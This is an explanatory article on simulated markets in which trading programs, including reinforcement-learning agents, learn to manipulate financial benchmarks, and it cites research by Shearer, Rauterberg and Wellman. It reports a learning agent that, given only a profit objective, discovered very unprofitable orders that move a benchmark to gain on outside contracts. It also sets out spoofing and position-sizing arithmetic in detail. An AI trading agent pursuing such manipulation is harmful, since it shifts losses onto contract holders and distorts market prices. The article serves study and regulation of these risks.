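# Simulated trading agents that learn to manipulate benchmarks and linked markets

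## What are benchmark and cross-market manipulation, and how can they be studied in a simulated market?

A financial benchmark is a published number that estimates a market value, such as the price of crude oil or the interest rate at which banks borrow from one another. Companies use benchmarks to set prices in commercial contracts, and traders use them to settle derivatives, which are contracts whose payout depends on the price of something else. Trillions of dollars' worth of commercial contracts take their prices from benchmarks, according to *Assessing Market Manipulation Claims in Benchmark Trading Matters* (End, Haas and Leonard, 2026).

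Benchmark manipulation means trading to move a benchmark and so gain on an outside position. An outside position is a holding whose value depends on the benchmark but which is not traded in the market where the manipulator is active. Cross-market manipulation means trading or quoting in one market to gain on a position in another. Researchers have studied both in simulated markets, and some have added programs that learn to trade by trial and error. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), a simulated trader with holdings tied to a benchmark learned strategies that gave up trading profit to gain more on those holdings.

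### Orders, trades and averages

Most financial and commodity exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book. A limit order states a quantity and a limit price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. An unmatched order rests in the book. When a new order matches a resting one, the trade happens at the resting order's price. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) uses this rule in its market model. The highest resting buy price is the best bid, and the lowest resting sell price is the best ask.

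Here is a short invented sequence, starting from an empty book:

| Trader | Order | Result | Best bid / best ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Sell 10 at 101 | Rests | none / 101 |
| B | Sell 20 at 102 | Rests | none / 101 |
| C | Buy 10 at 99 | Rests | 99 / 101 |
| D | Buy 15 at up to 102 | Buys 10 from A at 101, then 5 from B at 102 | 99 / 102 |
| E | Sell 10 at 99 or more | Sells 10 to C at 99 | none / 102 |

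D's order used up the cheapest offer and moved on to the next one, so the best ask rose from 101 to 102. This is called price impact, the change in price that a trader's own orders cause.

The volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, is the sum of price times quantity over all trades in a window, divided by the total quantity. For these three trades the sum is (10 × 101) + (5 × 102) + (10 × 99) = 2,510. Dividing by 25 units gives 100.40. (A plain average of the three prices would be 100.67, because it would give D's small purchase at 102 as much weight as the larger trades.)

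CME Group, the exchange operator, uses a VWAP to settle its crude oil futures, which are contracts to buy or sell oil at a later date. Each day its staff set the settlement price of the most active contract from the trades between 14:28 and 14:30 Eastern Time, so anyone who wants to shift that price needs to move the market only for those two minutes.

Some benchmarks use reported figures instead of trades. The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), now discontinued, estimated what banks paid to borrow from each other, based on figures from the banks themselves. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, point out that the banks had a financial interest in the result. A bank could push LIBOR by submitting a false figure, without trading. After a scandal over such false reports, regulators and market participants pressed for replacements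 based on actual transactions, including the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which tracks the cost of overnight loans backed by US Treasury securities. According to the New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data*, this rate is a volume-weighted median, found by ranking the trades by rate and taking the rate at the midpoint of the volume. In the example above, the midpoint of 25 units is the thirteenth, which traded at 101.

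Benchmarks based on transactions are harder to fake because someone has to make the trades, but a trader willing to pay for those trades can still manipulate the benchmark.

### Why a trader would accept a loss

In the earlier order book, B still has 15 units for sale at 102 after the fifth order. Suppose that a unit is really worth 100, and that another trader, M, holds 100 contracts that each pay one dollar per point of the VWAP. M buys all 15 of B's units, overpaying by 2 dollars on each and losing 30 dollars on the purchase itself. But the purchase raises the VWAP by 0.60, to (2,510 + 1,530) / 40 = 101.00. This makes M's contracts worth 60 dollars more, so M makes a net profit of 30 dollars.

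M's profit depends on the size of its outside position. With 50 contracts M would only have broken even, and with fewer it would have lost money. In many markets the volume of contracts that settle on a benchmark is far larger than the volume of trades that determines it, which makes this kind of manipulation attractive. The 60 dollars comes from whoever holds the other side of M's contracts. Half of it ends up with B, who sold 15 units for more than they were worth.

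Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman write the manipulator's objective as a sum:

total surplus = market surplus + ψβ

Market surplus is the gain from trading alone, β is the final value of the benchmark, and ψ is the size of the outside position. In M's case, ψ is 100, and the purchase lowers market surplus by 30 but raises ψβ by 60. A trader with a negative ψ profits when the benchmark falls, so it has a reason to sell too cheaply.

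### Real trades, false orders and linked markets

M paid for the units and kept them, so the purchase was real, and only its purpose made it manipulation. Finextra's *HFT firm Optiver pays $14m over oil price manipulation* describes how US regulators accused the trading firm Optiver of similar manipulation in the oil market in 2007, when it traded heavily just before the close.

Spoofing uses orders that the trader never intends to have filled. Suppose C's bid at 99 is still the best in the book, and a spoofer posts an order to buy 500 units at 98. Any seller will trade with C first, so C's bid protects the spoofer's order from being filled. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer sells to them at the higher price and cancels the 500-unit order. The simulated spoofer in Wang and Wellman's model keeps its large buy order one tick, the smallest price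 step, below the best bid and moves it whenever the best bid changes. The model lets it react instantly, so the false order never trades, but a spoofer in a real market runs some risk of having to buy the 500 units.

Cross-market manipulation relies on a link between two prices. For example, traders who deal in a fund that owns a basket of shares raise their quotes for the fund when the shares rise. Someone who already holds a lot of the fund can push up the share prices by buying some of the shares, perhaps at a loss, then sell the fund once its price follows.

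These methods can overlap, since a trader could spoof during a settlement window, but they depend on different things. M's trade counts toward a VWAP whether or not anyone changes their mind about what a unit is worth. Spoofing fails if nobody reads the order book, and trading in one market to move another fails if nobody connects the two prices. In a simulation, the researcher decides what the other traders pay attention to, which affects which of these methods can work.

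A trader can also manipulate a market without holding an outside position. In a pump-and-dump, the trader buys in a way that raises the price and then sells the same holding in the same market at a profit. Several of the learning experiments concern this simpler case.

### Markets made of programmed traders

An agent-based simulation is a simulated market in which many programmed traders interact under explicit rules. The order book works as it would on an exchange, and the traders' orders determine prices. Wang and Wellman report that advocates see the method as a middle way between mathematical theory and historical data. Mathematical theories of markets usually have to leave out the mechanics of trading to stay solvable, while historical data cannot show what would happen under different rules or with different traders.

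Most of the programs are background traders, which have no stake in the benchmark and supply the ordinary trading. In the models by Wellman and his co-authors, the asset has a fundamental value that is subject to random shocks and drifts back towards a long-run average. Background traders arrive at random times. Each one gets an imprecise reading of the fundamental value and combines it with a private value, which represents its own reason for holding more or less of the asset. The simulation then randomly assigns it to buy or sell.

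The simplest background trader is a zero-intelligence trader, which quotes its own valuation plus or minus a random margin and does not try to predict what others will do. If it values a unit at 100 and draws a margin between 0 and 4, it will bid between 96 and 100 or offer to sell between 100 and 104. In these models, the trader also takes an order already in the book if that order would give it a large enough share of the profit it was asking for.

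A zero-intelligence trader does not infer value from the order book, so a spoofer cannot mislead it about demand. Wang and Wellman therefore added traders that use heuristic belief learning. These traders estimate the chance that an order at each price would lead to a trade, based on whether recent orders did, and choose the price with the highest expected profit.

Traders might also change their strategies once a manipulator arrives. To allow for this, the same researchers use empirical game-theoretic analysis. They run the simulation many times for each combination of strategies from a list and estimate what every trader earns. Then they look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no trader would gain by being the only one to switch to another strategy on the list. The analysis cannot find strategies outside the list.

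### Traders that learn

A researcher can write manipulation directly into a program, as in the 2019 model by Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, whose manipulator shifted its quotes by an amount chosen from a short list. Researchers can use such a model to measure how manipulation affects a market, but not to test whether a program that only pursues profit would start manipulating unprompted. That test requires behaviour that is "learned rather than imposed", in the words of *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026).

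Simulated trading agents usually learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program adjusts its actions to raise a numerical reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, from an online introduction to the subject, defines the standard terms. The state is a description of the situation, and the agent may see only part of it. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it sees. The agent receives a reward after each action, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. An episode is one complete run.

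*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) gives a compact trading example. The agent observes its current holding, the time step and the current price, and it can buy or sell up to 15 units at a time. Its reward is an amount that depends on the price and the quantity traded, minus a cost that grows with the square of the quantity. Each episode lasts 21 steps, and the agent must start and end with a holding of zero. Training runs for 500 episodes.

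Their agent learns by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method several of the manipulation studies use. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced it in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) for simulated physics tasks such as driving a car. Older methods estimated the value of every available action and picked the best. That works when there are few actions, but a price or quantity can take any value in a range, and searching the whole range at every step is too slow.

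DDPG gets round the search with two neural networks. The actor takes in the state and puts out an action. The critic takes in the state and an action, and estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and keeps to its policy afterwards. After each step, training pulls the critic's estimate towards a target:

target = reward just received + γ × (critic's estimate for the next state and the actor's next action)

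Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Training then adjusts the actor so that its actions score higher with the critic.

The target can be positive for a trade that loses money, because it includes the critic's estimate of later rewards. Suppose a purchase loses 30 now, and the critic values what follows at 70 because a benchmark payout arrives at the end of the episode. With γ at 0.99, the target is −30 + 0.99 × 70 = 39.3, so the actor will shift towards making that purchase. At the start of training, the critic's estimates don't account for the payout. The critic has to learn to predict it from episodes in which the agent happened to push the benchmark in the profitable direction.

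DDPG adds random noise to the actor's choices during training. OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* explains that without this noise, the agent would probably try too narrow a range of actions to learn much. DDPG also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, and it computes the targets from slowly updated copies of its two networks. Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG learned very poorly in many tasks without those copies.

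### Why researchers simulate

Trading firms keep their strategies secret, so outsiders can rarely examine a real trading program or the reward behind it. Even a complete record of a firm's orders doesn't establish why the firm placed them. If a trader cancels a large order after a second, the order may have been a spoof, or the trader may have changed their mind. Wang and Wellman cite this difficulty of establishing intent as a reason spoofing persists.

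In a simulation, the researcher can create a motive to manipulate by giving a trader an outside position, and remove the motive by taking the position away. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman count this control as a main advantage over theory and historical data. The researcher can also run the same market with and without the manipulator, which is impossible in a real market. Because chance affects every run, this comparison needs many runs. Wang and Wellman ran 20,000 simulations for each combination of strategies, and the benchmark model used at least 50,000.

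Learning agents are another reason to use a simulated market. Trading firms often test strategies by backtesting, which means calculating what a strategy would have earned at historical prices. These prices do not respond to new orders, so an agent trained on them never experiences its own price impact. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) trained a trader with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best-performing strategies. The trader discovered manipulation in a simulated market where its trades moved prices. Mizuta concluded that a trader learning from backtests might never discover it, though the experiment used only one set of simulated background traders.

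Newer tools try to combine the two sources. Byrd, in *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams*, describes a simulator that feeds recorded orders into the same book as orders from programmed traders and learning agents. The recorded orders bring in real trading patterns, but they don't change in response to what the learner does. Programmed traders can react, but only in ways their designer allowed, and those design choices can determine whether manipulation is profitable.

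## When does pushing a benchmark pay?

The hand-written manipulator in the 2019 model by Shearer and colleagues chooses only how far to shift its prices. The paper gives every rule the traders follow, so the model is useful for investigating where the profit comes from.

### The market

Ten background traders and one manipulator trade a single asset for 10,000 time steps. The asset's fundamental value r starts at 100,000 and changes at every step t:

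r(t) = max{0, κ × 100,000 + (1 − κ) × r(t−1) + u(t)}

The shock u(t) is a random number that averages zero. The constant κ, which is 0.05, controls how fast the value returns to its long-run average of 100,000. Without a new shock, a value of 102,000 would fall to 101,900 at the next step, closing 5 per cent of the gap.

Each trader arrives at random, about once every 200 steps, or 50 times in a run. On arrival, it cancels any unfilled order it has, takes a noisy reading of the fundamental value and places an order for one unit, with equal odds of buying or selling. It can own at most ten units, or owe at most ten from selling units it did not have.

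The simulation prices all final holdings at the fundamental value at the end of the run, so traders need to estimate that value. A trader averages its new reading with its earlier estimate, giving the reading less weight if readings are noisy. It then moves the result towards 100,000 to allow for the fundamental value's drift back to that level, and adds its private value for the unit. The private values are 20 random draws with a standard deviation of about 2,236, sorted so that each further unit is worth less to the trader than the one before. Two traders who agree about the fundamental value can still both gain from a trade if the buyer has the higher private value.

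The benchmark β is the VWAP of all trades in the run, which is the average trade price because every trade is for one unit. Shearer and colleagues chose VWAP because theoretical work by Duffie and Dworczak, later published as *Robust benchmark design* (2021), had found it fairly robust. The manipulator's payoff is its trading surplus plus ψβ, as before, and ψ is either +40 or −40. A one-point move in the benchmark therefore changes the payoff by 40 points, while a one-point move in the asset's price changes it by at most 10, because of the limit on holdings.

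The researchers ran the model in three markets, with different shocks and different errors in the traders' readings:

| Market | Shock variance | Typical shock | Error variance | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low shocks, high noise | 10⁵ | 316 | 10⁹ | 31,623 |
| Medium shocks, medium noise | 5 × 10⁵ | 707 | 10⁶ | 1,000 |
| High shocks, low noise | 10⁶ | 1,000 | 10³ | 32 |

(The typical sizes are standard deviations, the square roots of the variances.)

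These markets are more alike than the table suggests, because less than 1 per cent of any shock is left after 100 steps and the final value is what matters to the traders. Until roughly the last 100 steps, a trader's best estimate of that value is very close to 100,000 in all three markets, however large the shocks or accurate the readings. A result that holds in all three is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it would be if shocks lasted longer.

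### Shifting the price

All the traders use zero-intelligence strategies with a margin between 0 and 1,000. The manipulator calculates its price the same way, then shifts it by an offset ε, upwards if ψ is positive and downwards if ψ is negative. For example, if it values a unit at 100,000 and draws a margin of 500, it would bid 99,500 or offer to sell at 100,500 without an offset. With ψ = +40 and ε = 2,500, it bids 102,000 or offers to sell at 103,000.

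The higher bid can raise the average price in two ways. If another trader is already offering a unit at, say, 101,200, the manipulator buys it, despite valuing the unit at only 100,000. If there is no such offer, the bid stays in the order book, and the next trader who sells to the manipulator gets 102,000.

At the higher selling price, the manipulator receives more for each unit it sells but misses sales that would have been profitable at 100,500. Its losses therefore come partly from overpaying and partly from these missed sales.

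The manipulator uses the same offset every time it arrives. It does not push harder when the order book is thin, or stop once the average has moved far enough. Shearer and colleagues call this a limitation, since a strategy that responded to market conditions might do better.

### Choosing how far to push

The manipulator can choose an offset of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. Each background trader can adapt by choosing one of five thresholds, from 0.1 to 1.0, for accepting an order already in the book. For example, a trader with a threshold of 0.8 that is asking for a profit of 500 will accept an existing order that gives it at least 400.

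Shearer and colleagues used empirical game-theoretic analysis to look for stable combinations of these choices. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes trading in financial markets as perhaps the most extensive use of the method. The method's main difficulty is the number of combinations. Ten interchangeable background traders can be divided among five strategies in 1,001 ways, and the manipulator's five options bring the total to 5,005. The researchers ran at least 50,000 simulations of each combination they tested, so covering all of them would have taken at least 250 million runs for each market and each direction of manipulation.

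They used an approximation to reduce the work. When they tested whether one background trader would gain by switching strategy, they let the other nine vary their strategies only in blocks of three. They also began with small sets of strategies and added others gradually, checking each time whether the equilibrium still held. They note that the method has performed well elsewhere but is still approximate.

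Every setting had an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose an offset of 2,500, which is two and a half times the largest margin that any trader asks for. (One caption in the paper equates this strategy with an ordinary background strategy, but the listed settings show that the zero-offset strategy is the one that matches.) The manipulator could have chosen 5,000, so at some point beyond 2,500 a larger push must have cost more than it brought in.

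### Who gains and who loses

Shearer and colleagues then compared equilibria with and without manipulation. With manipulation, the manipulator's trading surplus was lower but its total surplus was higher. The background traders as a group also gained, because the manipulator accepted bad prices, so as a group they had no reason to avoid it. Shearer and Rauterberg later reported the same pattern in a version of the model with learned strategies.

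Two of the results seem to conflict at first. The combined trading surplus of everyone in the market fell, while their combined total surplus rose. An invented trade shows how both can happen. A background trader has a unit that is worth 100,500 to it and sells the unit to the manipulator for 102,000. The unit is worth only 100,000 to the manipulator. The run has 24 other trades at an average of 100,000, so this one lifts the benchmark to 100,080. Compared with no trade, the effects are:

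| Party | From the trade | From the contracts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulator | −2,000 | +3,200 | +1,200 |
| Background seller | +1,500 | 0 | +1,500 |
| Holders of the other side of the contracts | 0 | −3,200 | −3,200 |
| Everyone | −500 | 0 | −500 |

The 500 is lost because the unit has moved to someone who values it less. Together, the two traders gain 2,700, but only because the contract holders on the other side lose 3,200. The model does not simulate those holders, so its total surplus omits their losses and can rise while the market works less well. Shearer and colleagues conclude that these holders bear much of the cost.

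They also argue, from a simplified case in which trading creates no surplus, that the manipulator gains more than the background traders do. In that case, the background traders gain whatever the manipulator loses in trading, so the manipulator gains more than they do only if its contracts bring in more than twice that loss. Manipulation can be profitable without meeting this condition.

The result that background traders benefit depends on their holding no contracts of their own. Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, models a market in which all traders may hold contracts tied to the price. Each trader pushes the price in its own favour, and together they make it a noisier measure of the asset's value. This makes the contracts less useful for insuring against price changes, and everyone can be worse off than if nobody had manipulated.

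### The arithmetic of a push

A simple formula shows why the manipulator would push the benchmark and why it would stop. The numbers are invented for illustration, not taken from the 2019 model.

Suppose a trader shifts its prices by x points, and each point of shift moves the benchmark by k points. The trader gains ψkx on its outside position. Suppose also that the shift costs it cx²/2 in trading surplus. The cost grows with the square of x because a larger shift causes more bad trades and increases the largest losses. If each point of shift adds c bad trades, a shift of x adds cx. If their losses are spread evenly between 0 and x, the average loss is x/2, and the total is cx²/2.

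The trader's net profit is then:

ψkx − cx²/2

Each additional point of shift earns the trader ψk but costs cx, which grows as the push gets larger. Profit is highest where the two are equal, at x = ψk/c.

Let ψ = 40, k = 0.05 and c = 0.01. Each point of shift earns 40 × 0.05 = 2, so the best shift is 2 / 0.01 = 200 points. This moves the benchmark by 10 points and earns 400 on the outside position. It also adds two bad trades that lose an average of 100 each, leaving a net profit of 200.

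The next table repeats the calculation for other positions. The last column deducts a fixed fee of 50, which the trader pays only if it pushes.

| Outside position ψ | Best push | Gain | Cost | Net profit | Net after a fixed fee of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −49.875 |
| 10 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | −37.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
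| 80 | 400 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 750 |

Without the fee, some push is profitable for any position, even a single contract, because the first tiny shift earns ψk per point and costs almost nothing. Doubling the number of contracts doubles the most profitable push and quadruples the profit.

If gains and costs had these shapes in the 2019 market, the manipulator's choice of 2,500 over 1,000 and 5,000 would imply an ideal offset between 1,750 and 3,750.

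### What makes a small push unprofitable

The conclusion about small positions holds only if the first bit of pushing costs almost nothing. This is plausible for a trader whose prices already maximise its trading profit. A slightly higher price then gains about as much on some trades as it loses on others, so a small change in either direction barely affects profit.

This is not true of trader M in the earlier order book example, who overpaid by 2 dollars from the first unit. A cost like this adds a term sx to the formula, and pushing pays only if ψk is greater than s. With s = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, a trader with 20 contracts or fewer should not push the benchmark. A trader with 40 should push by 100 instead of 200, and its profit falls from 200 to 50. Trading fees and the gap between the best bid and the best ask both add a cost of this kind.

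A fixed fee, by contrast, doesn't change the size of the best push, but it can make any push worse than doing nothing. In the table, the fee of 50 removes the profit for any position up to 20. The prospect of a fine can act like such a fee, provided that neither the chance of the fine nor its amount depends on the size of the push. For example, a 1 per cent chance of a 5,000 fine costs 50 on average.

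*Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) studies a market where fixed costs matter. On a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, a trader pays a fee to have a transaction included, whatever its size. The model gives each manipulated price a fixed cost as well as one that rises with the size of the change. The manipulator must therefore decide whether to manipulate each price at all, as well as the point at which moving it further stops being profitable.

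The formula also assumes that the contract pays a little more for every small move in the benchmark. Some contracts pay nothing until the benchmark crosses a threshold. Hernando-Veciana gives the example of blockchain loans that let anyone trigger a sale of the borrower's collateral once its value, as measured by a benchmark, falls below a set level. A push that stops short of that level earns nothing, so someone who wants to force the sale can profit only if the push is large enough to reach it.

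Finally, the trader must be able to make a small push. If the trader in the illustration could choose only 0 or 500, the two lowest values on the 2019 model's list, pushing would be profitable only with more than 50 contracts. Shearer and colleagues tested positions of +40 and −40 but none smaller, so their results cannot show whether a trader with two or three contracts would manipulate the benchmark.

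### The position compared with the market

The effect of a push on the benchmark, k, shrinks as other trading increases. In the invented trade above, the manipulator overpaid by 2,000 in a run of 25 trades and still made money. With 49 other trades instead of 24, the same purchase would have raised the benchmark by only 40 points. The contracts would have brought in 1,600, and the manipulator would have lost 400.

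Overpaying by one point on one of N equal trades raises the average by 1/N and earns ψ/N on an outside position of ψ contracts. If the unit is worth the same as the average price of the other trades, the purchase is profitable only when ψ is larger than N, meaning the outside position is larger than the whole volume of trading that sets the benchmark.

Real positions can be that large. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Zhang (2018) reported that a natural gas benchmark at the Houston Ship Channel in Texas drew on trades of about 1.4 million units of gas a week, while outstanding contracts covered more than 75 million units for many delivery months. Those contracts belonged to many holders on both sides, so the ratio shows only how much room there was for one trader to build a large position.

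The draft also describes a hypothetical trader who holds contracts on 10 million units of gas, buys 2 million units, and drives the price from 3 dollars to 5. The contracts gain 20 million dollars. Even if the trader paid 5 dollars for every unit and resold it for only 3, the loss on the gas would be 4 million dollars, plus the cost of storing it.

Even when the contract market is large, manipulation may not pay if many other firms are ready to sell gas as soon as the price rises, because the trader then has to buy far more to move the price. Zhang models this with n identical traders who settle the price in an auction and whose costs of holding the asset grow with the square of the amount, much like the cost in the formula above. In equilibrium, each extra contract leads a trader to bid for 1/(n − 1) more units at any given price. That is half a unit with three traders and a tenth with eleven,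 and it gets close to zero only with very many traders. A trader who could not move the price at all would have no reason to change its bids, because its contracts would pay the same whatever it did.

In the 2018 draft, Zhang used US regulators' data on large traders to estimate the largest participant's share of a market's capacity to absorb purchases and sales. The estimates ranged from about a tenth to a third. Where the share was about a tenth, contracts could cover about ten times the volume of the underlying trade before manipulation distorted the benchmark much. In the more concentrated markets, contracts could be a problem even if they covered little more than the underlying trade.

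In Zhang's 2021 version, traders can also choose the size of their outside position, which the 2019 model fixes in advance. They sometimes buy more contracts than they need for insurance because they expect to profit from moving the price later. The risk of a large position limits how many extra contracts they buy, since other traders are pushing the same price for their own reasons.

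## What did a learning agent do when its reward included a benchmark position?

The hand-written manipulator had to choose one price shift from a list of five and use it throughout a run. Shearer and Rauterberg also studied a trader that used the reinforcement-learning method DDPG to learn what price to put on each order. The learning trader earned more in total than the hand-written one by submitting very unprofitable orders that moved the benchmark. The experiment appears in a 2021 draft by Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, in the 2022 working paper, and in a 2023 version for ICAIF, a conference on AI in finance.

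*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) had already used a reinforcement learning agent to model a trader who spoofs. The benchmark experiment added a holding outside the market, so a trader could profit overall by making trades that were unprofitable on their own.

### What the learner had to find

The hand-written rule specifies which direction to push. The learner had to discover from its rewards that paying more than a unit is worth could be profitable, and then how much more to pay and when.

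The agent's task was easier in one respect, because it was the only trader learning. The background traders followed zero-intelligence strategies and did not adjust to it. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, illustrate how this can matter. They trained simulated investors whose trades moved prices and compared them with the best possible policy. The investors' behavior broadly matched that policy, but was smaller in magnitude when many of them were learning at once.

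The 2022 paper's abstract gives only the direction of the main effects, which matched the 2019 results. It omits the size of the learner's lead over the hand-written manipulator, the variables the learner observed, the range of prices it could choose, its network design, the length of training and the number of training runs. The number of runs matters because DDPG starts with random network weights and explores at random, so one run can produce a much better policy than another.

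The size of the lead matters because the hand-written manipulator was a fairly weak opponent. Under the simple formula in the previous section, its ideal shift could have been between 1,750 and 3,750. Its actual shift of 2,500 would earn about 82 per cent of the maximum profit if the ideal were 1,750, and about 89 per cent if it were 3,750. A learner that only found a better constant shift could therefore have beaten the hand-written manipulator by up to 22 per cent. A larger lead would be better evidence that the learner had learned to respond to the state of the market.

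Tsaknaki and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their 2026 study of a different kind of price manipulation. They computed the best strategy mathematically before training an agent, so they could measure how far the agent was from it as well as whether the agent beat a rival method.

### One training step

This example uses the trading rules of the 2019 market with invented numbers. The learner holds 40 contracts that each pay one point for every point of the benchmark, which is again the VWAP of all trades in the run. There have been nine trades so far, at an average price of 100,000.

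When the learner arrives, the simulation assigns it to buy. Its inputs might include its current holding, the time left, the best prices in the order book, the average price so far and its own valuation of the next unit. It values that unit at 100,000, and another trader is offering one at 101,500.

The actor, the network that chooses actions, outputs a sensible bid of 99,900. DDPG adds random noise of +1,900, so the learner submits a bid of 101,800. The bid matches the resting offer and trades at the offer's price of 101,500, so the learner overpays by 1,500.

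The average of the ten trades is now (9 × 100,000 + 101,500) / 10 = 100,150. It has risen by 150 points, which adds 40 × 150 = 6,000 to the value of the contracts at the current average. The reward for the step is −1,500 + 6,000 = 4,500.

When DDPG trains on this step, the critic, the network that estimates future rewards, is still untrained. Suppose it estimates that everything after the purchase is worth zero. The critic's training target for this bid is then 4,500. Training raises the critic's estimate for high bids in similar situations, and the actor shifts towards them, so the agent's policy now favours an overpayment that first happened by accident.

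This reward overstates the purchase's profit, though. Suppose that 15 more trades follow, all at 100,000. The average falls by 90 to 100,060, and the learner gives back 40 × 90 = 3,600 through small negative rewards. The purchase raised the final value of the contracts by only 2,400, so its real profit was 900. To learn this, the critic has to predict how much of a rise in the average will fade. The missing list of inputs matters because that prediction is hard to make without knowing how many trades have already gone into the average.

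### Why the timing of the reward matters

The researchers' reward credited changes in the value of the outside position as they happened. With ψ again as the size of the outside position and β(t) as the average so far at step t, it has this general form:

reward at step t = change in market surplus + ψ × (β(t) − β(t−1))

When these rewards are added up over a run, every intermediate average cancels out. If the average starts from a fixed figure, β(0), the total is:

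market surplus + ψ × (β(final) − β(0))

This is the manipulator's real profit minus a constant, ψβ(0), which no action can change. So without discounting, the best policy is the same as if the contracts paid out once, at the end.

What changes is how easily the agent can find that policy. Here is the overpriced purchase under both arrangements, compared with not making it:

| Reward for the contracts | At the purchase | Afterwards | Total |
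| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credited as the average moves | −1,500 + 6,000 = +4,500 | −3,600 | +900 |
| Paid once at the end | −1,500 | +2,400 | +900 |

With a single payment, the immediate reward for a purchase is negative. An untrained critic would undervalue the purchase, and the actor would move away from it before the critic's estimates reflected the larger payment that such purchases lead to later. With running credit, the critic overvalues purchases at first, so the agent starts by buying too much.

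A single payment at the end of a run is also harder to trace to the orders that caused it. Each trader in the 2019 market arrives about 50 times in a run, so the payment would have to serve as feedback on about 50 orders, and other traders affect it too. If the prices of the other 24 trades typically vary by 1,000 points around 100,000, the final average varies by about 200 from run to run. That changes the payment by about 8,000, more than three times what the overpriced purchase added, so the agent would need many runs to detect the effect of one order. Running credit contains the same chance variation in total, but spreads it over the run, and the agent receives the credit for a purchase right after making it.

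There is a problem of scale as well. The 40 contracts pay about 4 million points whatever the learner does, and the purchase changes this by 0.06 per cent. A critic whose predictions were off by 1 per cent would make errors of 40,000. Crediting only the changes removes the 4 million. (A designer could also remove most of it by subtracting a constant from the final payment, so this advantage does not depend on paying the agent as it goes.)

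These difficulties are familiar to trading firms. Hudson River Trading, which has tried reinforcement learning on its own trading task, says methods from other fields do not always transfer to markets because rewards are noisy and markets are only partially observable.

If the agent discounts future rewards, as DDPG agents normally do, running credit makes a push look more profitable than it is. The credit comes at once, while the losses as the push fades come later and count for less. With a discount of 1 per cent per trade, the purchase in the example looks worth about 1,100 instead of 900. Discounting could even make a losing trade look profitable. A trader with 24 contracts would lose 60 on the same purchase, because the contracts would gain 1,440 and the purchase costs 1,500, but its discounted rewards would add up to a gain of about 60. An agent with 40 contracts has a reason to push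 anyway, and the distortion is small, but it favours manipulation early in the run.

In the example, the agent never has to accept a loss now for a gain later, because the loss and the larger gain arrive in the same reward. Overpaying by one point on trade number n costs one point and immediately brings in ψ/n. With 40 contracts, that is a net gain on any of the first 39 trades, so even an agent that ignored the future completely would learn to overpay. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a learner can find manipulation when the reward comes quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can plan a long campaign around a distant payout.

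### Why very unprofitable orders can win

The rules of the 2019 market may explain, at least for buying, why a learner would do better with extreme prices even though the simple formula from the previous section gives a best size for the push.

Suppose that the learner values a unit at 100,000 and nobody is offering to sell. It leaves a bid in the book, and the next seller accepts it. There are 25 trades in the run, and all the others take place at 100,000:

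| Bid | Overpayment | Rise in final benchmark | Gain on 40 contracts | Net profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,500 | 500 | 20 | 800 | 300 |
| 102,500 | 2,500 | 100 | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| 110,000 | 10,000 | 400 | 16,000 | 6,000 |

Every additional point costs 1 and earns 40/25 = 1.6, so the best price is the highest one the simulation allows. The earlier formula had a best push because a larger shift increased both the number of bad trades and the loss on each. Here there is one trade whatever the bid, and only its price changes.

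A very high bid is also safer than it looks. If somebody is already offering a unit at 100,200, a bid of 110,000 buys it at 100,200, so the learner overpays by only 200.

Selling is different because an offer at 110,000 will probably find no buyer, and an order that does not trade has no effect on the average. The hand-written manipulator applied the same shift to its purchases and its sales, so it had to compromise. A shift of 5,000 might have worked very well for its bids but very badly for its offers. A learner that knows whether it is buying or selling can bid far above value when buying and ask a price that a buyer might accept when selling.

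As before, the outside position has to be larger than the number of trades. With 50 trades in the run, the bid of 110,000 would lose 2,000. The reasoning also assumes that sellers behave like zero-intelligence traders, who accept an absurdly high bid without raising their own prices afterwards. Since the profit in the table keeps rising with the bid, the researchers' limit on the learner's prices could have determined how unprofitable its orders became. The very unprofitable orders may therefore be a discovery about manipulation, or they may partly reflect that limit.

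### Did the manipulation arise without design?

Wellman, who co-wrote the 2021 draft, later described the result in *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking* (2023). He said the research had shown that an AI could learn on its own to manipulate a benchmark, "given only the objective of seeking profit". He was concerned that trading programs might come to use harmful tactics that nobody had specified. He contrasted this with the more familiar danger of people deliberately using AI to manipulate markets, and pointed out that much of the law depends on intent, which is difficult to apply to a program that learned the tactic itself.

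The experiment can be read as a proof of concept, so one successful case is enough, even in a simple market. Nobody wrote a rule for overpaying, but the agent learned one that did better than the rule people had written. Wellman's word "possibility" fits, since he did not claim to have shown that such learning is common or happens on real exchanges.

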